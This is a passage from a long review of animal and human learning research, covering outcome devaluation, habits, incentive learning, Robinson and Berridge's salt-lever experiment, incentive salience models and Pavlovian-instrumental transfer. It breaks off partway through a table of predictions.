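Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated an agent that always plans but keeps pressing a lever for a devalued food. The agent assumes that its experiences come from one or more hidden situations, called latent causes, each with its own rules about what leads to what. It infers which situation it is probably in from what it observes, such as the surroundings, whether there is a lever, and what its actions lead to. It then plans with the rules for that situation and revises only those rules. At first it favours explanations with few situations, but it adds a new one if events clash strongly enough with what it has learned.

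The simulated agent learned to press a lever for pellets over 30 or 60 trials. In 15 further trials without the lever, pellets made it ill. After the shorter training, the agent mostly assigned the illness to the situation it already knew, so it revised its rule about what eating pellets leads to. It then pressed much less than a control agent that had been ill without pellets. After the longer training, the illness contradicted a longer record of good pellets, so the agent more often inferred that it was in a new situation and didn't change its old rules. When the lever returned, the agent inferred that it was back in the old situation and pressed about as much as its control.

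The agent nevertheless refused a pellet when there was no lever, because that test resembled the illness trials. It pressed the lever because it wrongly predicted a good outcome, but an experimenter who ran the usual consumption check would conclude that devaluation had worked and that the pressing was a habit. A consumption check can therefore show that an animal dislikes the food without showing that the animal predicts a bad outcome when it is at the lever.

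Rats can behave in much the same way. Garrett and colleagues describe an experiment by Bouton and colleagues in which some rats became ill from pellets in a different place from where they had learned to press a lever. Back in the original place, these rats ate fewer pellets but pressed the lever as much as their controls. The simulation reproduced both results.

This does not prove that overtrained rats are making the same mistake, and Garrett and colleagues do not rule out model-free control. They also acknowledge that their account works less well when the experimenter devalues food by feeding the animal until it is full, because the animal is still full when it reaches the lever. Latent causes are therefore a better candidate explanation for Adams's rats, which had been ill, than for Iguchi and colleagues' rats, which were full.

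If a tone still makes a rat press for a food it has come to dislike, the tone may be triggering a stored response, or it may be restoring the old situation and with it the expectation of good food. Devaluation alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

### Looking for habits directly

All these difficulties arise because the standard test infers a habit from the lack of a devaluation effect. De Wit and colleagues write that it defines habits and goal-directed control "reciprocally", so someone who keeps pressing after devaluation may have a stronger habit or only weaker goal-directed control. They suspect that weaker control explains many of the results that researchers had attributed to excessive habits in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

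Failing to find a difference between valued and devalued actions is also weak statistical evidence that there is none, especially since many experiments use few animals. Watson and colleagues add that the result can depend on how much of the extinction test the researchers count. The difference is often largest at the start and shrinks as the animal gives up on both actions, so a longer test can make a goal-directed animal look habitual.

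A person may also have a goal that the experimenter overlooked. In a standard example of habit, people who often eat popcorn at the cinema eat it there even when it is stale. De Houwer (2019) argues that they may think the outing is incomplete without popcorn, even stale popcorn. That could be true, but it hardly explains why someone who meant to visit a friend drives to work instead.

Some researchers now look for behavior that a habit should produce. In a maze experiment with rats, Smith and Graybiel (2013) took faster runs and less hesitation at the turning point as signs of habit. Speed alone is weak evidence, because practice can also make a deliberate action faster. Errors that conflict with a person's goal are stronger evidence.

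Hardwick and colleagues (2019), whose study Watson and colleagues also describe, produced such errors. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. Some practiced only until they could do it reliably, and others practiced for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. When people had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, those with long training tended to press the old key, and those with short training did not. With more time, both groups pressed the new key.

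*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found a similar pattern when people had to switch between two sets of learned behaviours. Overtrained people were more biased towards their most practised behaviour when they responded within about half a second to a second. The bias had largely gone by 2.5 to 3 seconds, so fatigue or generally weak control is an unlikely explanation. In the snack experiments, each picture stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, so people had ample time to overrule a practised response.

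## Bodily state and the value of outcomes: incentive learning and the salt experiment

Outcomes also gain and lose value when the body's needs change. In several experiments, rats that had gone without water pressed harder on a lever that used to produce a drink only if they had already had that drink while thirsty. In another experiment, a signal for a disgustingly salty taste attracted rats the first time they encountered the signal after their bodies had begun to need salt. Researchers disagree about why these results differ, a disagreement that bears on whether a cue can make an animal want an outcome more before the animal has learned anything new about that outcome.

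### Learning what a drink is worth

Dickinson and Dawson (1988, 1989) trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned sugar solution and the other food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and tested them in extinction. Sugar solution is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, so a rat that knew what each action earned should have favoured the one for sugar solution. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) recount in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* that the rats did so only if they had earlier consumed both foods while thirsty. Without that experience, the food the lever had earned did not affect how much they pressed it.

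Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step incentive learning: learning by direct contact what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state. Balleine (1992) found that rats also need it when a need goes away. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets, and half of them had previously eaten such pellets when they were not hungry. Before the extinction test, some rats ate as much ordinary food as they liked. Of these, the rats that had eaten the pellets when full pressed less than hungry rats, while the others pressed as much as hungry rats. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) found the same result in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

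Lopez and colleagues repeated the design with thirst. Over six days, 32 rats alternated between going without water and drinking freely. Half tasted a flavoured drink on their thirsty days, and the rest tasted it on their other days. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Before the extinction test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. The table gives the presses of each of the resulting four groups of eight rats as a percentage of that group's presses in the last training session.

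| First tasted the drink when | Tested when | Presses in extinction | Presses once the lever worked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

Only the rats in the top row pressed significantly less than the others in extinction. The 107% is surprisingly high for a session without rewards, and with eight rats it may be partly due to chance. In the last column, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less for the drink than the thirsty groups did, which confirms that it was worth less to them. The rats in the second row apparently had to get the drink again before they pressed less for it.

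In a further experiment, 36 rats learned one action for a drink they had tasted when thirsty and another for a drink they had tasted when not thirsty. When they were tested while not thirsty, they cut back on the action for the second drink. As with Colwill and Rescorla's two actions, a general loss of interest cannot explain this.

However, researchers can't easily be sure what a rat has already learned. Shipley and Colwill (1996) used a weaker sugar solution and found that rats that had been switched from hunger to thirst favoured it at once, with no special experience. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they used a weaker solution. They suspect that it tasted much like water, which every laboratory rat has drunk while thirsty.

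### Tasting a food again after illness

Incentive learning also affects devaluation by illness. *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson (1991) in which rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then fell ill, either immediately or after a delay too long for an aversion to form. Later, away from the lever, some rats tasted the sugar solution again and others got only water. In extinction, pressing fell only in the rats that had fallen ill immediately and had then tasted the sugar again, so the aversion reduced pressing only after the rat had experienced the bad taste.

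Dickinson has described a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, being sick after eating watermelon and drinking too much wine. The next morning Dickinson went looking for more watermelon, first felt nauseous near the stalls, and gagged on tasting the fruit. The illness had already created an aversion to watermelon, but this did not affect the plan to buy some because Dickinson had not yet experienced the aversion.

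Many devaluation procedures include this second tasting without the experimenter planning it. When the experimenter pairs a food with illness several times, the rat tastes it again at every pairing after the first. A rat that eats pellets for an hour until it is full also learns what pellets are like on a full stomach. Balleine's rats filled up on ordinary food instead, so they had no chance to learn this. A rat that keeps pressing after a treatment without a second tasting may be doing so because it still values the pellets as it did before, rather than from habit.

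### The lever and the flap

In Balleine's 1992 experiment, rats also had to push open a flap to reach the food after pressing the lever. Rats trained hungry pressed often when tested full, but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained full pressed slowly when tested hungry, but opened the flap often. These rats had had no incentive learning, so their lever pressing still depended on how hungry they had been in training, whereas their flap opening changed immediately with their current hunger.

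The flap may have smelled of food. But Balleine and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1995 when they trained rats to perform two actions in sequence. Incentive learning had little effect on the action just before the food and a larger effect on the earlier one.

### The salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a cue's value could change before the animal had tasted the outcome in a new bodily state. They fitted 12 rats with thin tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever in the opposite wall, with a different sound, signalled sugar solution, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats received the liquids regardless of what they did.

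The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe salt shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so this need should have been new to the rats. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid.

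The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it, then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most of them also made the movements that rats make in response to pleasant tastes, such as licking their paws, though salt water had never tasted pleasant to them. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever.

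Later that day, the experimenters squirted the salt water into the rats' mouths again, and this time the rats mostly reacted as if they liked it. Several days later, when the rats' salt levels were back to normal, they were much less attracted to the lever.

A stored response cannot explain the approach, because the rats had learned to retreat. Their expectations had not obviously changed either, since they had no new evidence about what followed the lever. The need for salt also did not make them more active towards levers in general. The cue and the need had to occur together, which makes this the closest result so far to a cue-triggered drive. But the rats were approaching a signal, and none of their actions had ever produced salt, so the experiment does not show that the cue would make them work for it. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have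 made it easier for another metal lever to become attractive.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports further support from an experiment that used tones instead of levers and recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry. At first, these neurons responded strongly to the tone for sugar but not to the one for salt. Once the rats needed salt, the neurons responded to the salt tone at least as strongly as to the sugar tone. Rats cannot approach a tone as they can a lever, so approach to an object does not explain the change.

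In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When neither compartment contained liquid, rats short of salt preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. Swapping the two groups' bodily states reversed these preferences.

The need for salt may not have been new to the rats. Ordinary rats may sometimes run slightly short of salt and then eat faintly salty food, which would be a form of incentive learning. This would explain the result only if the rats applied that lesson to a far saltier liquid that had disgusted them every time. That seems unlikely, but the experiment does not rule it out.

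### Incentive salience and its formula

Robinson and Berridge explain their result by incentive salience, the property that makes a cue or reward attractive and hard to ignore, which Berridge calls "wanting". Berridge traces the idea to Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivating properties of the reward it predicts. Toates added in the 1980s that the cue's effect depends on the body's present state, much as food tastes better to a hungry person. On this view, the brain recalculates a cue's attractiveness at each encounter from what it has learned and what the body now needs, rather than simply recalling how attractive the cue was before.

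*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009) expresses this as

Ṽ(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γ × V(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is the cue's pull, r is the reward value the animal has learned to attach to it, and V(s′) is the learned value of what comes next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The new part is κ (kappa), which stands for the present bodily state compared with the state during learning. It is 1 if nothing has changed, more than 1 if the animal now needs the outcome more, and less than 1 if it needs it less. The function r̃ adjusts the learned value in one of two ways:

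r̃ = r × κ  or  r̃ = r + log κ

Suppose that training has left the salt lever with a value of −1.3, a figure from the paper's simulations, and that nothing of value comes later. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lever keeps its value. If κ rises to 2, the additive version gives −1.3 + 0.7 = −0.6, so the lever is still repulsive, but less so. If κ rises to 5, it gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, and the rat should approach. Multiplying by κ would instead give −1.3 × 5 = −6.5 and send the rat further away.

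Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a cue's pull changes only in size, as when hunger makes a food cue more attractive or amphetamine makes neurons in the ventral pallidum respond more strongly to a cue for sugar. They use addition for reversals such as the salt result, because a negative multiplier would reverse the ranking of outcomes. If three strengths of salt water had values of −0.5, −0.9 and −1.3, multiplying by −1 would make the most unpleasant one the most valuable. Adding 1.6 to each gives 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3, which preserves their order.

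The sugar lever kept its old pull because each need has its own κ. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe a difficulty with this, although Berridge had helped write the formula. If a rat had stored only the number −1.3 for a lever, it could not tell whether the number came from salt or from something bitter, so it could not know which κ to apply. It must also remember what the lever predicts. Dayan and Berridge therefore regard the formula as a description of how much the pull changes, which leaves open how the brain produces the change. Because researchers have no independent measurement of κ for the salt experiment, they can choose a value that fits the result, so the result is weak evidence for the formula in particular.

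### Why the two results differ

Dickinson and Balleine proposed in 1994 that bodily needs affect behaviour through two processes. In the Pavlovian process, bodily needs directly change how strongly a cue motivates behaviour. In the instrumental process, the animal acts on the value it has given to the outcome, which it can learn only by consuming the outcome in the relevant bodily state. The salt lever was a Pavlovian cue, so its effect changed at once, whereas pressing the lever for sugar solution was an instrumental action.

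Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, cite evidence against attributing the contrast to something special about salt, a different need from thirst. Rats learned while hungry that a cue predicted a nourishing liquid, and the cue could motivate them when they were later thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson used the same switch from hunger to thirst.

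Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) separated the two processes using salt itself. In simplified form, one group of rats pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water for free, while another group pressed for plain water and received salt water for free. The experimenters then induced a need for salt and tested the rats in extinction. Both groups pressed equally, although only one had ever earned salt by pressing. The need increased pressing, and more so in rats that had received more salt water during training. It seems that being in a place associated with salt aroused the rats, and that they pressed the lever because it was there, regardless of what it had earned.

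The two processes also respond differently to drugs. Dayan and Berridge note that blocking dopamine receptors weakens the motivating effect of Pavlovian cues but leaves incentive learning intact.

The rat's pushing of the flap is harder to explain. It gets the rat its food, so it looks like an instrumental action, yet hunger affected it immediately. Balleine and Dickinson treat it as a Pavlovian approach to food. That may be right, but the explanation would be circular if hunger's immediate effect were the only reason for calling it Pavlovian. An omission schedule, like the one Holland used for approach to the food tray, would provide an independent check.

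Dayan and Berridge think the Pavlovian process is itself model-based, meaning that it computes value from a predicted outcome. The salt lever makes the rat predict a salty taste, and the brain then evaluates that taste given the body's shortage of salt. Neither a model-free store of past values nor an ordinary planner using remembered outcome values would have produced a positive value, because the rats' past experiences of the salt water were all bad. Something else must supply the new value, and Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody has fully worked out how. The procedure may be fairly simple, because in an experiment by Wirsig and Grill (1982), rats without a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, still changed their response to something they had learned to associate with salt.

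If the brain can work out new values like this, it is unclear why lever pressing should have to wait for another tasting. Dayan and Berridge mention a possible answer from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005). A rat that plans may know that sugar solution should be good for thirst but be unsure how good, because it has never tried it while thirsty. Its stored action values are out of date, but the rat has no sign of this, so it relies on them until tasting the solution while thirsty removes the uncertainty. Predictions from a Pavlovian cue may be more certain because they do not depend on whether an action works. If so, both results could come from the same knowledge of the world, with different rules for when to act on it.

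A 2024 proposal attributes the difference to how close the outcome is. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the liquid arrived as the lever withdrew. In the thirst experiments, the rat had to press, walk to the drink and open a flap. According to the proposal, specific predictions, such as "salt is about to touch my tongue", feed into inborn circuits that check them against the body's needs, but these predictions fade quickly with delay or distraction. It also describes a general prediction of how well things will go, which can cover more distant outcomes but depends on what has been good before.

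This would explain why flap opening changed with hunger and lever pressing did not, and we wouldn't have to decide which of them is Pavlovian. It also fits Dickinson's watermelon, which caused nausea only at close range. It can also explain the behavior of Dickinson and Nicholas's rats, because they had always been in the chamber when they tasted salt but had pressed the lever some seconds earlier.

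Most experiments do not separate the effect of closeness in time to the outcome from that of the type of learning, because Pavlovian cues usually come just before the outcome and trained actions usually come earlier. One way to separate them would be to withdraw the salt lever ten seconds before the squirt. If closeness matters, the lever should become much less attractive when the rat needs salt. Another would be to have a lever press squirt sugar solution straight into the mouth of a hungry rat, then test the rat when it is thirsty. Pressing should rise without any incentive learning if closeness is enough, but stay the same if instrumental actions always need incentive learning.

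### Pavlovian responses that ignore devaluation

Pavlovian responses do not always change when the value of an outcome changes. Dayan and Berridge describe experiments by Holland and Rescorla in which a cue that directly preceded food lost much of its effect when the food lost its value. A cue that had preceded only the first cue, and never the food, was less affected. Long training may make the predicted outcome vaguer, so that an animal expects "something tasty" instead of a particular food. The animal would still be predicting an outcome, but devaluing one food might not change that prediction.

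Devaluing an outcome can also change one of a person's responses to a cue but not another. Pool, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, showed five pictures to 29 people in a brain scanner. Four of the pictures were usually followed by a video of a sweet or salty snack on the left or right of the screen, and the fifth was usually followed by no snack. During training, people's pupils responded differently to the snack pictures than to the fifth picture, and their eyes moved to the side where the snack was due. They then ate one of the snacks until they liked it much less. In the test, black patches hid the videos so that, as in an extinction test where a lever earns nothing, people's responses had to rely on what they had already learned.

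People's pupil response fell more for pictures of the snack they had just eaten than for pictures of the other snack (Bayes factor of about 45 to 1 in favour of a difference). For eye movements, the Bayes factor was nearly 4 to 1 against a difference, and people still looked towards the place where the unwanted snack would appear.

The eye movements depended on knowing where the snack would appear, which eating it had not changed, so their insensitivity to devaluation does not make them a habit. Brain activity also did not divide neatly into value-sensitive and value-insensitive systems. In Pool and colleagues' data, the snack's value affected activity in a region that tracks reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and received reward. Those errors are the usual teaching signal in model-free learning, so this region, which included part of the ventral striatum, might have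 been expected to ignore devaluation. An experimenter would have concluded from pupils alone that these people's Pavlovian learning was sensitive to devaluation, and probably the opposite from eye movements alone.

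## General and specific transfer: two effects of a cue on a separately trained action

The salt experiment left open whether a cue would make a rat work for an outcome. Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, or transfer for short, measures this.

The procedure has three phases: Pavlovian training with a sound and food, instrumental training with a lever and food but no sound, and an extinction test in which the experimenter occasionally plays the sound while the rat has access to the lever. The two training phases can come in either order.

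Food could link the sound directly to the lever press only if a press earned food while the sound was on, which never happens in training or in the test. The sound could also be linked to the press indirectly, through the thought of the food. To test for this indirect link, the experimenter also needs a cue for a food that pressing the lever never earned.

### Two levers, three cues and three foods

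Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, developed a design with two actions, three cues and three outcomes. For example, one rat's left lever earned food pellets and its right lever earned sugar solution. In ten later sessions, the rat heard a tone, a white noise and a clicker 40 times each, for two minutes at a time. It got free pellets during the tone, free sugar solution during the noise, and free salty polycose solution, which neither lever had ever produced, during the clicker. Food arrived every 30 seconds on average during each sound. Other rats had different combinations of levers, sounds and foods, so that a natural preference for one lever or sound could not produce the result.

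In specific transfer, a cue favours the action that earned the outcome the cue predicts. In this example, the tone would favour the left lever and the noise the right. In general transfer, a cue increases actions that earn outcomes other than the one it predicts, as when the clicker makes the rat press both levers faster. Campese and Laurent (2023), in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, add that the two outcomes should be of the same broad kind, so a cue for one food should increase work for another food, but not work to escape a shock.

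Both effects are possible because a rat can learn several things about what a cue predicts. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* explains that a rat trained with a tone that predicts sugar may remember the sugar's flavour and texture, when and where it arrives, and how good it is. Remembering the flavour favours the lever that earns sugar, while expecting something good could make the rat more active without favouring either lever.

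Corbit and Balleine tested the levers on separate days. For the first eight minutes of each test, the rat could press a lever but heard no sound. Two-minute periods with and without sound followed until each of the three sounds had played three times. In the silent periods, the groups averaged between 2.5 and 3.6 presses a minute, which left plenty of room for a cue to raise the rate.

### Computing the two effects

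The presses per minute in this table are invented.

| Cue | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar solution) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Tone (pellets) | 7 | 3 |
| Noise (sugar solution) | 3 | 7 |
| Clicker (polycose) | 5 | 5 |

The rate without a cue is the baseline. General transfer is the rise above it during the clicker:

general transfer = 5 − 3 = 2

Specific transfer compares the change on a lever during the cue for the same food with the change during the cue for the other lever's food:

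specific transfer = (7 − 3) − (3 − 3) = 4

The baseline cancels out of the second sum but is still worth measuring. Rates of 5 and 1 would also give a specific transfer of 4, but half of that would come from the rat pressing less during the wrong cue than at baseline.

The clicker may measure general transfer better than the tone does, although both predict a food that the right lever never earned. In the table, the tone leaves pressing on the right lever at 3. Corbit and Balleine found the same pattern in undamaged rats, in which the cue for the other lever's food did not raise pressing even though that food was equally good. They suggest that the memory of a particular food brings to mind the action that earned it, which holds back other actions. If so, the tone could have a motivating effect on the right lever that the suppression cancels out. The clicker's food brings neither action to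 mind, so the clicker's motivating effect can show.

That pattern also helps rule out the possibility that any sound in a quiet chamber makes rats more active. If it did, the cue for the other food should have increased pressing too.

Many experimenters have used only one lever, one cue and one food. With just the tone and the left lever, they would record a rise from 3 to 7 presses a minute but could not tell how much of it was general transfer and how much was specific. Suppose a second group of rats pressed both levers 7 times a minute during all three sounds. Its general transfer would be 4 and its specific transfer 0, but its results on the left lever with the tone would be the same as those in the table.

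### Rats that go to the food instead

A cue for food also sends rats to the food cup, and they aren't pressing a lever while their heads are in it. In *The role of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis*, a study of another brain region, undamaged rats put their heads into the cup about once a minute before a cue and nearly eight times a minute during it.

Suppose each visit takes three seconds. The rat then spends 3 seconds of each minute at the cup before the cue and 24 seconds during it. If it presses six times a minute whenever it is free, its overall rate will fall from 5.7 to 3.6 presses a minute. Even if the cue made it press 50% faster in its free time, the overall rate would still fall slightly, to 5.4. An experimenter who counted only presses would conclude that the cue had no effect on motivation, or even reduced it.

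Time spent at the cup mostly affects general transfer, because specific transfer is the difference in pressing between the cues for the two levers' foods, and the rat is likely to visit the cup during both. It can also distort comparisons between groups. A drug that made rats less interested in the cup would give them more time to press and so appear to strengthen transfer. Experimenters therefore need to record cup visits as well as presses, and to check whether the cue still has an effect during the time the rat is free to press.

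A cue can also change the force of responses as well as their number. *Triggering Avoidance* tested people with cues for unpleasant events and measured both which response they chose and how much force they used. Specific transfer appeared only in the choices and general transfer only in the force, so counting choices alone would have missed general transfer.

### Damage that removes one effect and spares the other

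For a while, studies using different versions of the procedure seemed to conflict about the role in transfer of the amygdala, a brain structure important for learning about rewards and dangers. Hall, Parkinson and colleagues (2001), in *Involvement of the central nucleus of the amygdala*, trained rats with one lever and one food cue. Damage to the amygdala's central nucleus abolished transfer, but damage to the neighbouring basolateral amygdala did not. In the same year, Blundell and colleagues used two actions and two foods and found that basolateral damage did abolish transfer.

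Corbit and Balleine suspected that the two groups had measured different effects. They ran the design with three cues on 10 rats with basolateral damage, 10 with damage to the central nucleus and 12 that had surgery without damage. The undamaged rats showed both kinds of transfer. The rats with basolateral damage pressed a lever no more during the cue for its food than during the cue for the other lever's food, but they still pressed more during the cue for the third food. The rats with central damage favoured the lever whose food the cue predicted but showed no clear general transfer.

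This pattern, in which each kind of damage removes one effect and spares the other, is called a double dissociation. It is better evidence for separate processes than the loss of only one effect would be. If general transfer were just a weak form of specific transfer, perhaps because polycose tastes a little like sugar, damage that removed specific transfer should have removed general transfer too.

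The groups were small, though, and the test of whether damage affected the two kinds of transfer differently was significant only at the .05 level. The paper also reports "p < 0.38" for the comparison of general transfer between undamaged rats and those with central damage, presumably a misprint, since the text calls the difference significant.

Basolateral damage also disrupted the effect of devaluation on lever pressing. In another experiment in the same paper, rats ate as much of one food as they wanted and then had both levers in extinction. Undamaged rats and those with central damage cut back on the lever for that food, but rats with basolateral damage pressed both levers at similar rates. They could still tell the foods apart, because when offered food directly, they ate less of the one they had just had. It seems that their actions no longer depended on the particular food, whether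 the test used a cue or a change in the food's value.

Corbit and Balleine found another double dissociation in 2011, this time in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives signals from the amygdala and a large supply of dopamine. Damage to its outer part, the shell, abolished specific transfer and spared general transfer. Damage to its inner part, the core, did the opposite. Temporarily switching off each part just before the test had the same effects, so the damage had not simply prevented the rats from learning. Rats without a working shell can still choose between levers according to the current value of the foods, so the shell's role is narrower than that of the basolateral amygdala. The shell seems to be needed when a cue guides the choice, but not when the food's value does.

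*Changes in Dopamine Transmission in the Nucleus Accumbens Shell and Core* summarises work by Corbit and colleagues that found the same division using alcohol. A cue for alcohol made rats press more for both alcohol and sugar, while a cue for sugar increased pressing only for sugar. Switching off the core weakened the alcohol cue's general effect, and switching off the shell weakened the sugar cue's specific effect. Whether a cue's effect is general or specific can therefore depend on the reward it predicts as well as on the design of the experiment.

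None of this shows what either process does, because two brain circuits could support two kinds of expectation as easily as an expectation and a drive.

### What happens when the rat is no longer hungry

If general transfer comes from a motivational state, it should depend on what the body needs. Corbit, Janak and Balleine (2007) trained hungry rats and then let some of them eat ordinary food freely before the transfer test. General transfer disappeared in the rats that were no longer hungry, but specific transfer remained.

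These rats still showed specific transfer, pressing a lever more during the cue for that lever's own food. Their general transfer must therefore have disappeared for some reason other than a full stomach making them too sluggish for any cue to speed up their pressing.

Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022) removed general transfer in a similar way in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*. A cue for one food had made rats work harder for a different food, but it no longer did so after the rats had filled up on a food not used in training. The rats had learned nothing new about the training foods, so fullness itself must have weakened the cue's effect.

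General transfer therefore changes with bodily state as quickly as attraction to the salt lever did, which is what Dickinson and Balleine's Pavlovian process would produce. Specific transfer looks more like the use of information that the cue signals pellets, which is still true when the animal is full.

### Amphetamine and cue-triggered pressing

Wyvell and Berridge (2000) tried to increase a cue's motivating effect directly. Their rats pressed one lever for sucrose pellets, while a second lever did nothing. Later, with both levers locked in place, a light on the sucrose lever came on 50 times for 30 seconds each, followed each time by three free pellets. A comparison group got as many lights and pellets, but at unrelated times. Before each extinction test, the experimenters injected the shell of the nucleus accumbens with either amphetamine, which increases dopamine signalling, or a drug-free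 solution.

The light made the trained rats press the sucrose lever more, and larger doses of amphetamine made this effect larger. With amphetamine, their pressing during the light reached nearly four times the level without it. When the light was off, the drug had no significant effect on pressing of the sucrose lever. In the comparison group, the light slightly raised pressing on both levers, and amphetamine did not add to that. An experimenter who had only compared pressing with the light on and off would have counted this small general increase as transfer.

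The light was on the lever, so it might have made rats press more just by drawing them towards it. Wyvell and Berridge therefore trained another group with sounds from speakers on the wall and removed the levers during the Pavlovian phase. Amphetamine again increased pressing during the sucrose cue, to more than twice its level without the drug, and had no effect during a sound that had never been followed by food.

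They then tested whether the drug made sugar taste better. Eleven other rats received a bittersweet mixture of sugar and quinine through tubes into their mouths, and an observer who did not know each rat's dose counted tongue movements, paw licks and other reactions. Amphetamine did not increase the reactions that rats make to pleasant tastes, and if anything made them slightly rarer. Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking" rests partly on this finding that the drug increased work for sugar with no sign of increasing the pleasure of tasting it. The taste test included no light or tone, so it measured the drug's effect on pleasure but not the cue's.

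The result also leaves the target of the "wanting" uncertain. The cue increased pressing on the sucrose lever but not on the other lever, which had never produced a reward. The cue might have made the rats want sucrose in particular, or it might have energized any action that had ever been rewarded. Including a lever for a different food would have distinguished these possibilities.

The experiment also does not rule out that amphetamine strengthened the expectation of pellets during the light. Wyvell and Berridge take the fact that pressing fell back when the cue ended as a sign of a temporary motivational state rather than a lasting belief about food. But an expectation that depends on the cue would also end when the cue did.

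### Faster work in a rich environment

There is an explanation of general transfer that needs no drive at all. Niv, Daw, Joel and Dayan (2007) modelled an animal that chooses how fast to work as well as what to do. Working fast is tiring, but working slowly uses up time in which the animal could be earning something. If we leave out costs that do not depend on speed, a press that takes τ seconds costs

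cost = C / τ + R × τ

where C measures how tiring it is to hurry and R is the average reward per second, which is what a second of the animal's time is worth. The cost is lowest when

τ = √(C / R)

If C is 40 and R is 0.1, the best time per press is √400, or 20 seconds, which makes three presses a minute. If a cue signals a rich period and R rises to 0.4, the best time falls to 10 seconds and the rat should press six times a minute. A taxi driver can take shorter breaks on a busy evening for the same reason, without wanting money more than usual.

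This rat needs only a single number, R, for how rich its situation is. A rise in R is a changed expectation, so it would not count as a cue-triggered drive under the definition used here. Yet it would produce much of what experimenters have seen. The clicker should speed up pressing on both levers, whatever they earn. After a large meal, every food is worth less, so the clicker should raise R by less and general transfer should shrink. R cannot explain specific transfer, because one number for the whole situation would not make the rat prefer the left lever to the right.

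The model has its own difficulty explaining transfer, because the food in the Pavlovian phase was free. A rat that presses slowly loses none of that food, so free food should not make its time more valuable. If 0.3 of the 0.4 in the example arrives whatever the rat does, only the remaining 0.1 belongs in the formula, and the best time per press is still 20 seconds. The clicker should speed the rat up only if the rat lumps free and earned food together, or takes the clicker as a sign that pressing will earn more food too. Neither would be surprising, because one overall average is easier to keep than two, and outside the laboratory, a place where food turns up by itself is often a good place to search for more.

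Wyvell and Berridge's amphetamine experiment partially tests Niv and colleagues' proposal that the steady background level of dopamine tracks the average reward. If the proposal is right, a drug that raises dopamine for the whole session should make rats press faster throughout, but the rats pressed the sucrose lever significantly more only when the cue was on. This result counts against the simplest version of the proposal. However, amphetamine might amplify whatever dopamine signal is already there, and the cue might provide most of that signal. In that case, the drug would have increased the rat's estimate of how much reward was currently available, and the result would fit a changed expectation as well as it fits "wanting".

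A better test would make early presses delay food. Suppose a lever press delivers food only if the rat has waited at least ten seconds since its last press, and each early press restarts the wait. A rat that has learned this and merely expects a rich period has little reason to press early. If the clicker still made it press too soon, a sensible estimate of the value of time could not explain the extra pressing. But the rat might have a fixed tendency to speed up whenever it expects food, even when this doesn't help, so attributing the result to a drive would require a further test.

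## Transfer after devaluation in animals

Experimenters can combine devaluation with transfer to test whether a cue still makes a rat press for a food it no longer wants. In the earlier example, the left lever and the tone were paired with pellets, and the right lever and the noise with sugar solution. The experimenter devalues the pellets with the levers removed, then returns both levers and plays both sounds in an extinction test.

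Baseline pressing on the left lever should fall if the rat presses to get pellets. The experimenter also measures how much each sound raises pressing above baseline. The sugar solution has kept its value, so the noise and the right lever provide a comparison within the same rat.

### What each account predicts

The formula strength = S + P × V gives a prediction for each account. With the same numbers as before (a stored response S of 1, an expectation P of 0.1 and a pull V of 10), each lever's baseline is 2, and the cue for its own food raises this to 3. Devaluing pellets lowers the left lever's baseline to 1, though it would not change the baseline of a rat that pressed purely from habit. What the tone does next depends on how it works:

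| What the tone does | Left lever (pellets), silence → tone | Right lever (sugar solution), silence → tone |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the stored response of pressing left | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Doubles the expectation that pressing left will pay | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
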